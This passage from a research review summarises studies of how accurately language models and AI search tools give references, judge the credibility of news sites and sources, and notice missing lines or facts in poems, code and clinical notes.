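|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
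| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| Identifier (DOI) | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |

The scoring for authors was lenient, because only the first author's surname had to be correct, and the prompt had supplied it. When the researchers required every author's surname, accuracy fell to about 80%. Most of the errors in titles were small differences in wording or formatting, so the scoring for titles was harsh.

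About 60% of the errors were missing fields. Only 1.8% of fields contained an invented value. A reader can see that a page number is missing, but has to look up the paper to find out that one is wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the gap between well-known and recent papers that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The gap could also arise because search engines hold less information about new papers. GPT-5's training data ends in October 2024, so it can't have memorised AI papers from 2025 or 2026, yet its accuracy was 59.7% on those from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026. Differences in search may also explain why Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 57% and 55%.

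The researchers then used the tool clibib to fetch each paper's full record from bibliographic databases, and asked the models to correct their entries against it. Field accuracy rose to 91.5%, and 78.3% of entries were now correct in every field. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

Letting the models call the tool themselves while they searched helped less. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.7%, compared with 92.5% when it corrected a finished entry. GPT-5 and Claude also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields they had got right.

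This comparison favours the separate correction step. In that step, clibib looked up each paper using a link or identifier from the researchers' own data, whereas the models had to find one themselves. The researchers had also used clibib to collect many of the correct answers, so its records would tend to match them. The gains may therefore be smaller for a user who starts with only a title. Even so, accuracy on issue numbers rose by 19 points when the models called clibib themselves.

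### Eight chatbots, with or without search

In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five subjects, then searched for all 400 works by hand. Of the references, 26.5% were entirely right, 33.8% had errors in some details, and 39.8% were wrong or invented. Their paper, *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025), does not report whether search was turned on.

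Grok and DeepSeek invented no references. Gemini invented 12% of its references, ChatGPT 38%, Claude 64%, Perplexity 72% and Copilot 100%. Copilot gave essentially the same ten references for every subject, changing the titles and journals but keeping the authors, years and page numbers.

The researchers don't state whether search was on. Perplexity is a search product, so its 72% might mean that search failed or that the chatbot answered without searching. The study therefore can't show how much search helps.

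The ranking also reflects the kinds of sources each chatbot cited. Across all eight chatbots, 78% of the references to journal articles were wrong or invented, compared with 13% of the references to books. At least 80% of the references from Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini were to books, many of them standard textbooks, while Claude and Perplexity cited mostly recent articles.

The 2025 ranking is no guide to which chatbot to use now, because newer models have made it out of date. The Claude model it tested was 3.5 Sonnet. In Topaz and colleagues' test of references written from memory, at most 22% of the newer Claude Opus 4.6's references were invented, although that test asked for a particular missing paper.

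### Whether the source supports the claim

An answer can give an accurate reference and a working link to a source that contradicts it. To measure how often this happens in law, Magesh and colleagues tested three research tools that retrieve documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both made by Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

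The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, including bar exam questions, questions about changes in the law, simple facts about cases, and questions with a false premise. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

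| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search, but Ask Practical Law AI did so partly by not fully answering most questions. Of its answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated. When the two Thomson Reuters tools answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

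Some wrong answers cited real cases that contradicted them. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court decided the opposite in that case. Lexis+ AI treated an earlier California ruling as current law and cited the case that overturned it. A lawyer would have to read the cases to find either error.

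Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the text is complete and leaves out cases marked as overruled, which would leave readers without a citation for the claims they most need to check.

These rates are out of date. Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, but they ran the tests in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX, also advises caution because the study seems to describe older versions. The distinction between a source that exists and one that supports the claim still applies to newer versions.

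In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed SourceCheckup, an automated method for assessing the references that models give. Rao and colleagues report that, in the SourceCheckup study, 40 to 70% of links from models without search were valid. Wu and colleagues concluded that models with search avoid invented links. That conclusion no longer holds, because all ten search systems in the 2026 link study gave links that failed and had no archived copy.

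Deep research systems also have trouble matching claims to sources. Zhong and colleagues tested several in DRACO (2026), a benchmark covering many subjects. Rao and colleagues report that the systems were weakest in factual accuracy and citation quality, and that the best system scored 65% for citation quality. On an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy was 78 to 94%. The two tests score citations differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that systems got worse.

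A system can also score high for support even when some of its links fail. Rao and colleagues point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes the cited pages can be opened. If 10% of a system's links fail and 90% of the working ones support their claims, a reader can confirm only 81% of the citations.

### Models as reference checkers

Checking references takes a lot of work, but a second model might be able to do it. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out the faulty references from those they were given. A reference counted as faulty if it cited a work that doesn't exist or had a serious error in the title, authors, venue, year or identifier.

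One test set contained 3,586 correct references and 2,500 others made by altering correct ones. The second contained 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts and scholarly sites. In this table, a miss is a faulty reference that the model accepted, and a false alarm is a correct reference that it rejected.

| Checker | Altered set: misses | Altered set: false alarms | Real set: misses | Real set: false alarms |
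|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 94% | 25% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 11% | 82% | 11% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Two of the leading models behaved very differently on the two sets, although Shi and colleagues describe the results as consistent. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the correct references in the altered set but almost half of those in the real set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly all the correct references in the altered set and about a quarter in the real set. A checker's results on artificial errors may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a real manuscript.

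GPT-5.2 judged 56% of the references in the real set correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro judged 84% correctly. Both caught at least three quarters of the faulty references, but a checker that accepted every reference would have been right more often, 86% of the time.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose two of a manuscript's 100 references are faulty. If GPT-5.2 performed as it did on the real set, it would flag about 47 correct references and catch one or two faulty ones. The author would have to check about half the list by hand and might still miss an error. CiteAudit's own system, at its reported rates, would flag about five correct references.

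That system uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare each reference with search results. If it finds no match on the web, it searches scholarly databases. The software runs these searches itself, and the model must base its decision only on the results. In contrast, Shi and colleagues found that chat models often did not run a verifiable search even when instructed to. Some of the chat models' errors may therefore come from judging references from memory, which might also happen when a user asks a model to check a reference.

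The same team created the system, the test and the rules for what counts as faulty, so the advantage may not hold in an independent test with other rules. However, the result fits the BibTeX study, in which comparing an entry with a fetched record worked better than leaving the whole task to the model.

### Confidence when search is on

Search could improve calibration by raising accuracy, as answer options did in Chhikara's experiment, without making a model better at telling its right answers from wrong ones.

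The tests of links, BibTeX entries and legal tools didn't ask the systems to state their confidence, so they can't show whether search improved calibration. To find out, researchers could ask the same questions with and without search and compare ECE and AUROC. They would also need separate confidence figures for whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim, since search could help with only the first.

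*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by the Columbia Journalism Review and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, offers some evidence about confidence as shown by wording and refusals. In February 2025, researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The task was easy with an ordinary search engine, because the researchers had chosen excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results.

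The eight tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often. Even with search, the tools still tended to guess. Some publishers blocked the tools from their sites, which explains why a tool might fail to find an article but not why it named the wrong one.

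The companies have since replaced these models, so the error rates no longer describe current products. The finding that search tools rarely decline to answer may also be out of date, because some newer models decline far more often than their predecessors when they answer from memory on AA-Omniscience. Researchers would have to repeat CJR's test to find out whether such models also decline after a failed search.

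Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, tested three widely used models on real users' questions and found that built-in search did not consistently improve the models' answers. They judged the answers on fairness and safety as well as factual accuracy.

Ceron and colleagues cite two studies in which users trusted responses more when web search was present. If users extend this trust to wrong answers as well as right ones, links will make some wrong answers more convincing.

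A reader can discover a citation mistake more easily when the link is broken than when it leads to a real source. In CJR's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, so anyone who clicked would have seen a problem. The link to *Robers v. United States* leads to a real Supreme Court decision, so only someone who reads the decision will learn that it contradicts the answer.

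## Experiments on judging how credible a source is

A source can be unreliable even when the reference to it is accurate and it supports the claim. Judging credibility can mean rating a named source, deciding which of two conflicting sources to follow, or keeping an unreliable source from influencing an answer. Language models do much better at some of these tasks than at others, so the common claim that they cannot reliably judge a source's credibility is too broad.

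### Rating news sites

The organisations NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rate news sites. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared their ratings with those of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. The models read the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and called each site reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word.

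The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They were less consistent on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called a third of them unreliable. They also matched MBFC on more than 90% of the sites it gave a high or low credibility rating. GPT-4o mini and Llama called most of MBFC's medium-credibility sites unreliable, while Gemini split them about evenly. These answers aren't clearly errors, since the models had only two labels to choose from.

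Among the sites NewsGuard rated reliable, all three models rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The smallest group had only 40 sites, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

These results show that even small models from 2024 could usually tell well-regarded news sites from notorious ones, but not how they did it.

### Remembered reputation

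A model's training text contains many opinions about famous outlets, and may also contain the professional ratings. A model could therefore agree with the raters by repeating an outlet's reputation, without assessing anything on the page.

Loru and colleagues tested this by giving the models only each site's web address. The homepage had added little. Without it, Gemini's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misclassifies sites, dropped from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's dropped from 0.79 to 0.77. The journal version with six models, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), suggests that models may match experts through word associations rather than by applying criteria.

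Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models pictures of news articles and asked whether each came from a credible, trustworthy news source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the outlet's name at the top of the page moved the probability of "yes" from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for *The New York Times*. Ranking the eight outlets by this probability largely matched MBFC's ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, though the true correlation is very uncertain with only eight outlets.

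They then gave the articles either named sources or warning signs of poor reporting. The outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much effect as the content. An article with warning signs still received a "yes" probability of about 83% when it appeared under a respected outlet's name. Across seven models, an outlet's name or web address could outweigh the content, but the author's name and the page layout could not.

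It's debatable how far this is a fault. The question was about the news source, and an outlet's record is good evidence of its credibility. A reader who knows nothing else should trust Reuters more than the *National Enquirer*. Reputation is a poor guide when an outlet has changed, when a respected outlet publishes a bad article, or when a site is too new or obscure to have a reputation.

### Sites the model doesn't know

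Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tested this last case with 60 news sites, 20 at each of MBFC's three credibility levels. Thirty were new, and the other thirty were established sites represented only by recent articles. GPT-5.5 got 55.7% right when rating the sites from its own knowledge, compared with 33% for guessing.

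Their own system got 92% right without seeing the sites' names. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, to check each article against Google search results and look for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It weights articles by recency, with 1 for a site's latest year, ½ for the year before and ⅓ for the year before that. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, then turns the results into a rating.

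The comparison favours the system, because the researchers had trained its decision tree on MBFC's ratings of other sites, while GPT-5.5 had no examples of where MBFC draws the line between low, medium and high. Still, a model can evidently help rate a site it has never seen if the software makes it examine articles and look up evidence.

When models had nothing to examine, some guessed from a site's name. Llama 3.3 gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium rating because it "appears to be a website related to immigration and visa services", which was wrong. Gemma 3 27B described gooddaytemple.com as an established Californian charity with public financial reports and a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. It credited quantisophy.com to a trader with a doctorate in physics and rated it high. MBFC rates all three sites low, and Eldifrawi and colleagues found that Gemma had made up its justifications.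 Their examples are illustrations and don't show how often models guess this way.

According to Eldifrawi and colleagues, an earlier audit of nine models by Yang and Menczer found that larger models often refused to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones were more likely to make errors. The nine models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with experts' ratings. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a site deserves its rating, because the models may have learned the same reputation from similar training text.

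### Whether professional ratings are a sound standard

All these studies treat professional ratings as the right answers. Those ratings are at least fairly consistent with each other. MBFC's and NewsGuard's correlate at 0.81 (Lin and colleagues, 2023, cited in Eldifrawi and colleagues), well above the correlation between models and experts in Yang and Menczer's audit.

Agreement between raters doesn't prove that they measure the accuracy of what a site publishes. MBFC's credibility rating combines factual accuracy with political bias, traffic and how long the site has existed, so a new site starts at a disadvantage even if everything it publishes is true. A model that favours famous, long-established outlets will agree with MBFC partly because MBFC also scores sites on traffic and age.

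A site's rating is also a poor guide to the credibility of a single article. MBFC rates Fox News low, but the only Fox News article in Eldifrawi and colleagues' collection was factual and neutral, so their system rated the site high. Although that rating was wrong for the site, it may have been right for the article. The system made mistakes only on sites with fewer than eight articles.

Ceron and colleagues, who used MBFC to score the sites that models found by searching, warn that it covers only Western sources. Academic papers, government reports and company websites also need different standards from news sites, so models that judge news sites well may not judge these well.

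### When two sources conflict

A model with search often retrieves pages that disagree. If the model already knows the answer, or one answer is more plausible, its choice won't show how much weight it gives to the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoids both problems by using invented facts about 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things. Each of its 7,440 test cases has two tables that differ only in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions of that detail are equally plausible.

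They attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person and a social media user. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded its token probability with and without the sources:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the government source is then 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

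Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This order is a sensible default, but repetition could reverse it. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, every model chose it over the government's answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still chose the government's answer. Showing the same user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

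Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better, and combining it with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences.

The models' explicit ratings also sometimes differed from their choices. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the model named the source it had favoured in the conflict test, usually by a wider margin, and in 38 it named the other one.

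These models had to answer with a letter, without written reasoning, and most are small by current standards. Most also rarely chose "can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, even when neither table had a source. The experiment shows that source labels influence models in a mostly sensible direction, but the influence is easy to override. It can't show whether a leading model that reasons first would make the same mistake.

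### Many pages with one origin

Repetition on the web is harder to spot, because sites restate each other's claims in different words. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on such cases. In one scenario, several pages give 1204 as the founding date of a fictional town, but their citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. A good answer would mention the weak origin instead of calling the date well established.

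The researchers supplied all the pages, so the models didn't have to find them. In matched control scenarios, at least two independent primary records supported the claim. A further test removed the clues in the wording. Every page had the same neutral style, and the only difference was whether the citations led back to one origin or two. The table shows how often models presented the claim as an established fact:

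| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral wording, one origin | Neutral wording, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

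GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's older o3 clearly used the citations. Claude Haiku and Sonnet did well only when the original page sounded unreliable. GPT-5.5's perfect score in the "Weak origin" column is partly a result of how the scenarios were chosen, because the researchers used GPT-5.5 to check that each origin was weak before accepting a scenario, so its score in the neutral test is better evidence.

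Models that failed could often identify the problem when asked. GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases as weak or circular. Yet when it had to answer from its own summary, without the pages, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. Attaching its label to the summary reduced that number to 3. Users of an ordinary chatbot can apply the same remedy by asking where a claim came from before asking whether it is true.

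Every test scenario showed which page cited which. Real websites often omit this information, so a model would have to infer copying from dates and similar wording. Jiao and colleagues therefore can't say how often models mistake copied claims for independent evidence on the open web.

### Keeping unreliable sources out of an answer

Sometimes the only source with an answer is unreliable, and the model should ignore it. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses three tasks to measure whether models do this. The name stands for "Synthetic Media Literacy", because GPT-4o wrote most of the documents, imitating sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to fan fiction and the anonymous forum 4chan. The documents cover fictional subjects, such as made-up government agencies and natural disasters, so models can't answer from memory.

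- **Ignoring a dubious source.** The model gets one untrustworthy document and 15 irrelevant ones, and a question that only the untrustworthy document answers. It should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different answers. The model should give the reliable one.
- **Filtering a summary.** A reliable and an unreliable document each contain different facts. The model should write a summary without using the unreliable one.

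In every task, the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. This table shows the failure rates when the unreliable source was 4chan and the reliable one, where there was one, was *Britannica*:

| Model | Ignoring | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |

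The models could usually choose the better of two answers but seldom rejected a bad source when it was the only one. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the best at this, repeated the answer from fan fiction 71% of the time.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better in all three tasks. Their results support this for contradictions, where o3 and o4-mini made far fewer errors than GPT-4o in almost every comparison. But in the first task, both models did about as badly as GPT-4o. In the summaries, o3 used facts from 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed documents more often than GPT-4o did, whichever reliable source accompanied them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, did well in both of these tasks, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its advantage.

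The model can recognise in its written reasoning that a source is unreliable and still use it. In one case, it noted that a fan fiction document was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. It then drafted a summary that alluded to a grant programme found only in the story, and the final version named the programme.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted conflicting details into 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Error rates rose to 29% for GPT-4o and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the scoring counts "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that answer in 22% of cases, so it rarely repeated the unreliable site's version.

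The first task comes closest to showing that models can't act on their judgements of credibility. But the test is artificial, and some models suspected that the subjects were fictional. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the test can't show how often newer models repeat a dubious page when they have no alternative.

### The sources AI search cites

In ordinary use, a search system chooses which sources a reader sees. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. Most queries came from topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025.

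The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of Google or Bing results listed 10.3. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% came only from AI services. When an AI service and a traditional engine returned the same site, it was most often the traditional engine's top result.

The AI services' sources were no more credible than the search engines'. Bing had the highest average on a scale based on MBFC's ratings, and most AI services fell between Bing and Google. ChatGPT and Gemini scored below Google, with Gemini the lowest of all. AI search also didn't protect users from malicious sites, which made up 0.23 to 0.34% of the sites each AI service cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

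The credibility ranking depends heavily on how MBFC rates a few sites. Wikipedia accounted for almost a third of the rated citations and 41% of Gemini's. It scores −0.9 on the researchers' scale from −10 to 10, whereas the SMeL Test treats it as a reliable source. Bing's lead came largely from links to bing.com, which scores 6.3 and made up 28% of Bing's rated sites. Scoring Wikipedia differently or excluding Bing's links to itself could change the order.

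The comparison also can't isolate a model's judgement, because the underlying search index determines which pages the model can choose from. It does show that a short list of citations doesn't necessarily reflect careful selection. Gemini cited no website for readers to assess in 38% of its answers, and Grok cited none in 82%.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when problems discovered after publication make it unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers retracted before October 2023. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and the models' training data extended well past the retractions, but GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%.

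The models' answers did reflect some information about retractions. All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when we would expect about one such match at most by chance. They also wrongly called a paper retracted only 28 times in almost 49,000 usable answers about titles and abstracts from a collection of 34,070 papers.

As with reference checkers, though, even a few false alarms matter when real cases are rare. On average, the models detected 15% of retracted papers and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the others. If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, only about one in five of their "retracted" answers would be right. The models' explanations don't help much, because the detailed reasons they gave for real retractions were usually at least partly wrong, and they sometimes wrote entire retraction notices for sound papers.

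The prompt may have lowered the detection rate. It told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A direct question about what they remembered might have produced better results.

Asking a model to find a paper's flaws can't replace checking the paper's status, because models report flaws in too many papers to identify the ones that deserve suspicion. Thelwall asked the same models whether papers contained "clear errors" of method, and they answered yes for most papers in every journal. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97%. In a hand check of 30 papers, only two of the reported problems looked plausible and serious.

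### What searching can and can't add

A paper's original abstract doesn't mention a later retraction, so neither a model nor a human expert, however capable, could discover it from the abstract alone. The same applies to undisclosed funding, an author's earlier misconduct, or a claim copied without attribution. None of these experiments gave models information about funding or an author's past errors, so they can't show how well models would use it.

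Expert fact-checkers leave a page to search for who is behind it and where its claims originated. Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tools to do the same for 71 news sites, but barred them from looking up existing ratings. Gemini ran a web search for only 23% of the sites, and GPT-4o mini for only 20%. The researchers recorded the steps the models took, but not whether those steps improved the models' ratings.

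A model that does search may still miss the evidence it needs. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 750 tasks, such as investigating Wikipedia edits and moderating Reddit posts. In these tasks, the visible information often pointed to the wrong decision and the decisive evidence was on another page. The agents reached the relevant pages but rarely extracted that evidence, and 12.6% of their attempts cited made-up facts.

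The newest models are still largely untested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 traced claims well when researchers supplied the pages, and Eldifrawi and colleagues' system rated unfamiliar sites well when software ran the searches. Neither experiment tested what a leading model does when it must decide for itself whether to investigate a source. Researchers could test this by giving such a model a set of new sites and recently retracted papers, blocking existing ratings of the sites, and comparing its judgements with and without live search.

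## Evidence on noticing what is missing

A second common claim is that language models cannot notice what a record lacks. It covers three different kinds of gap:

- A text that the model can read lacks a passage, such as an allergy that a doctor's note leaves out.
- An archive doesn't hold a record, such as a letter that a user has asked for.
- A literature contains no study of a certain question.

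A model can find the missing allergy by comparing the note with a transcript of the consultation. But someone has to know what an archive holds to establish that it lacks a letter, and what everyone has published to establish that nobody has studied a question.

### Lines removed from poems, number lists and code

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents are poems (100 to 1,000 lines long), lists of numbers (in rising, falling or random order) and GitHub pull requests (proposed edits to a program). For the poems, the researchers told the models that a student had recited the text from memory and might have skipped some lines.

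They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall, the share of missing lines that the model listed, with precision, the share of listed lines that were missing. Precision matters because a model could get perfect recall by listing every line of the original.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
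| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These are poor results for a task that a short program could do perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line. Reasoning raised Claude's average by less than three points and Gemini's by almost eight, and the two models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per document.

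The researchers also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines instead of removed ones. The models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code edits. GPT-4.1 mini found almost every line inserted into a poem but scored only 30% on removed lines.

Part of this difference may come from the choice of insertions. The inserted lines came from a *Harry Potter* dataset, so a model could spot them in a poem or a piece of code by their style alone. Removing a line adds no out-of-place text to spot. Inserting lines by the same poet would make the comparison fairer.

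Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that removing many lines creates longer gaps, which a model can fill by copying a continuous stretch of the original. The scoring may also contribute, because each wrongly listed line lowers precision more when few lines are missing.

### Whether attention explains the failures

Transformer language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each new token draw on the most relevant earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues propose that omissions are hard to find because a removed line leaves no tokens to attend to.

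Marking each gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Using a row of ten underscores as the placeholder also helped, but less.

These gains are consistent with the attention hypothesis, but also with other explanations. A placeholder shows how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader. The model can also attend to the removed line, because it is still in the original. To find it, the model has to check whether each line of the original recurs in the copy, and it may make errors over hundreds of lines.

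A later result suggests that the limit is not fundamental. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, reran AbsenceBench while testing a format for describing benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4, a transformer released in 2025, scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. However, the results depended heavily on the procedure. In a first attempt, the model failed to follow instructions on long inputs and scored 71 over all three kinds of text with the original prompts. Its score rose to 96 after the researchers reran the test in smaller batches and checked that each was complete.

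Code edits remained difficult for Claude, which scored 44.7 with the original prompt and 23.4 with a more general one. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but its score was low because it listed 13 lines per edit when fewer than four were missing. Listing too many lines may also have lowered the original scores on code edits, where the best model reached only 40.

### Missing parts in pictures

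The official site for AbsenceBench, the benchmark from *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models, so evidence about the models of 2026 has to come from related tests. One of these, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), reports how nine recent models answered questions about 452 images, each edited to remove an essential part of what it showed. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

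Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the models, correctly answering "not visible" for 70% of the edited images, compared with 54% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Human annotators got 98% right. Every model scored at least 94% on the unedited originals, so they understood the question. When the models were wrong about an edited image, they more often called the absent part clearly visible than hard to see.

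Unlike AbsenceBench, this test doesn't supply the original for comparison, so a model has to detect that something it expects is missing. The errors suggest that models often answer according to what they expect instead of what the picture shows. The result may not carry over to text, but it shows that models much newer than those in AbsenceBench still have trouble detecting what is missing.

### Omissions in clinical notes

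Missing text can cause harm in medicine. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. Developers often check the notes with a judge, a second model that reads both the transcript and the note, then reports problems.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language-model judges catch omissions. They checked and repaired notes against transcripts of simulated consultations, then made flawed copies, 293 with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

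Eight versions of an ordinary judge, all using the same GPT-family model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A Gemini-family judge showed the same gap. In practice, a judge sees one note without an intact copy. Under that condition, the best ordinary design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

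Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times, and having software optimise the prompt all failed to make it usable. These methods mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged, whether or not anything was missing.

### Checking one fact at a time

The remedy was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts, such as whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy. Fox and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

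1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note.
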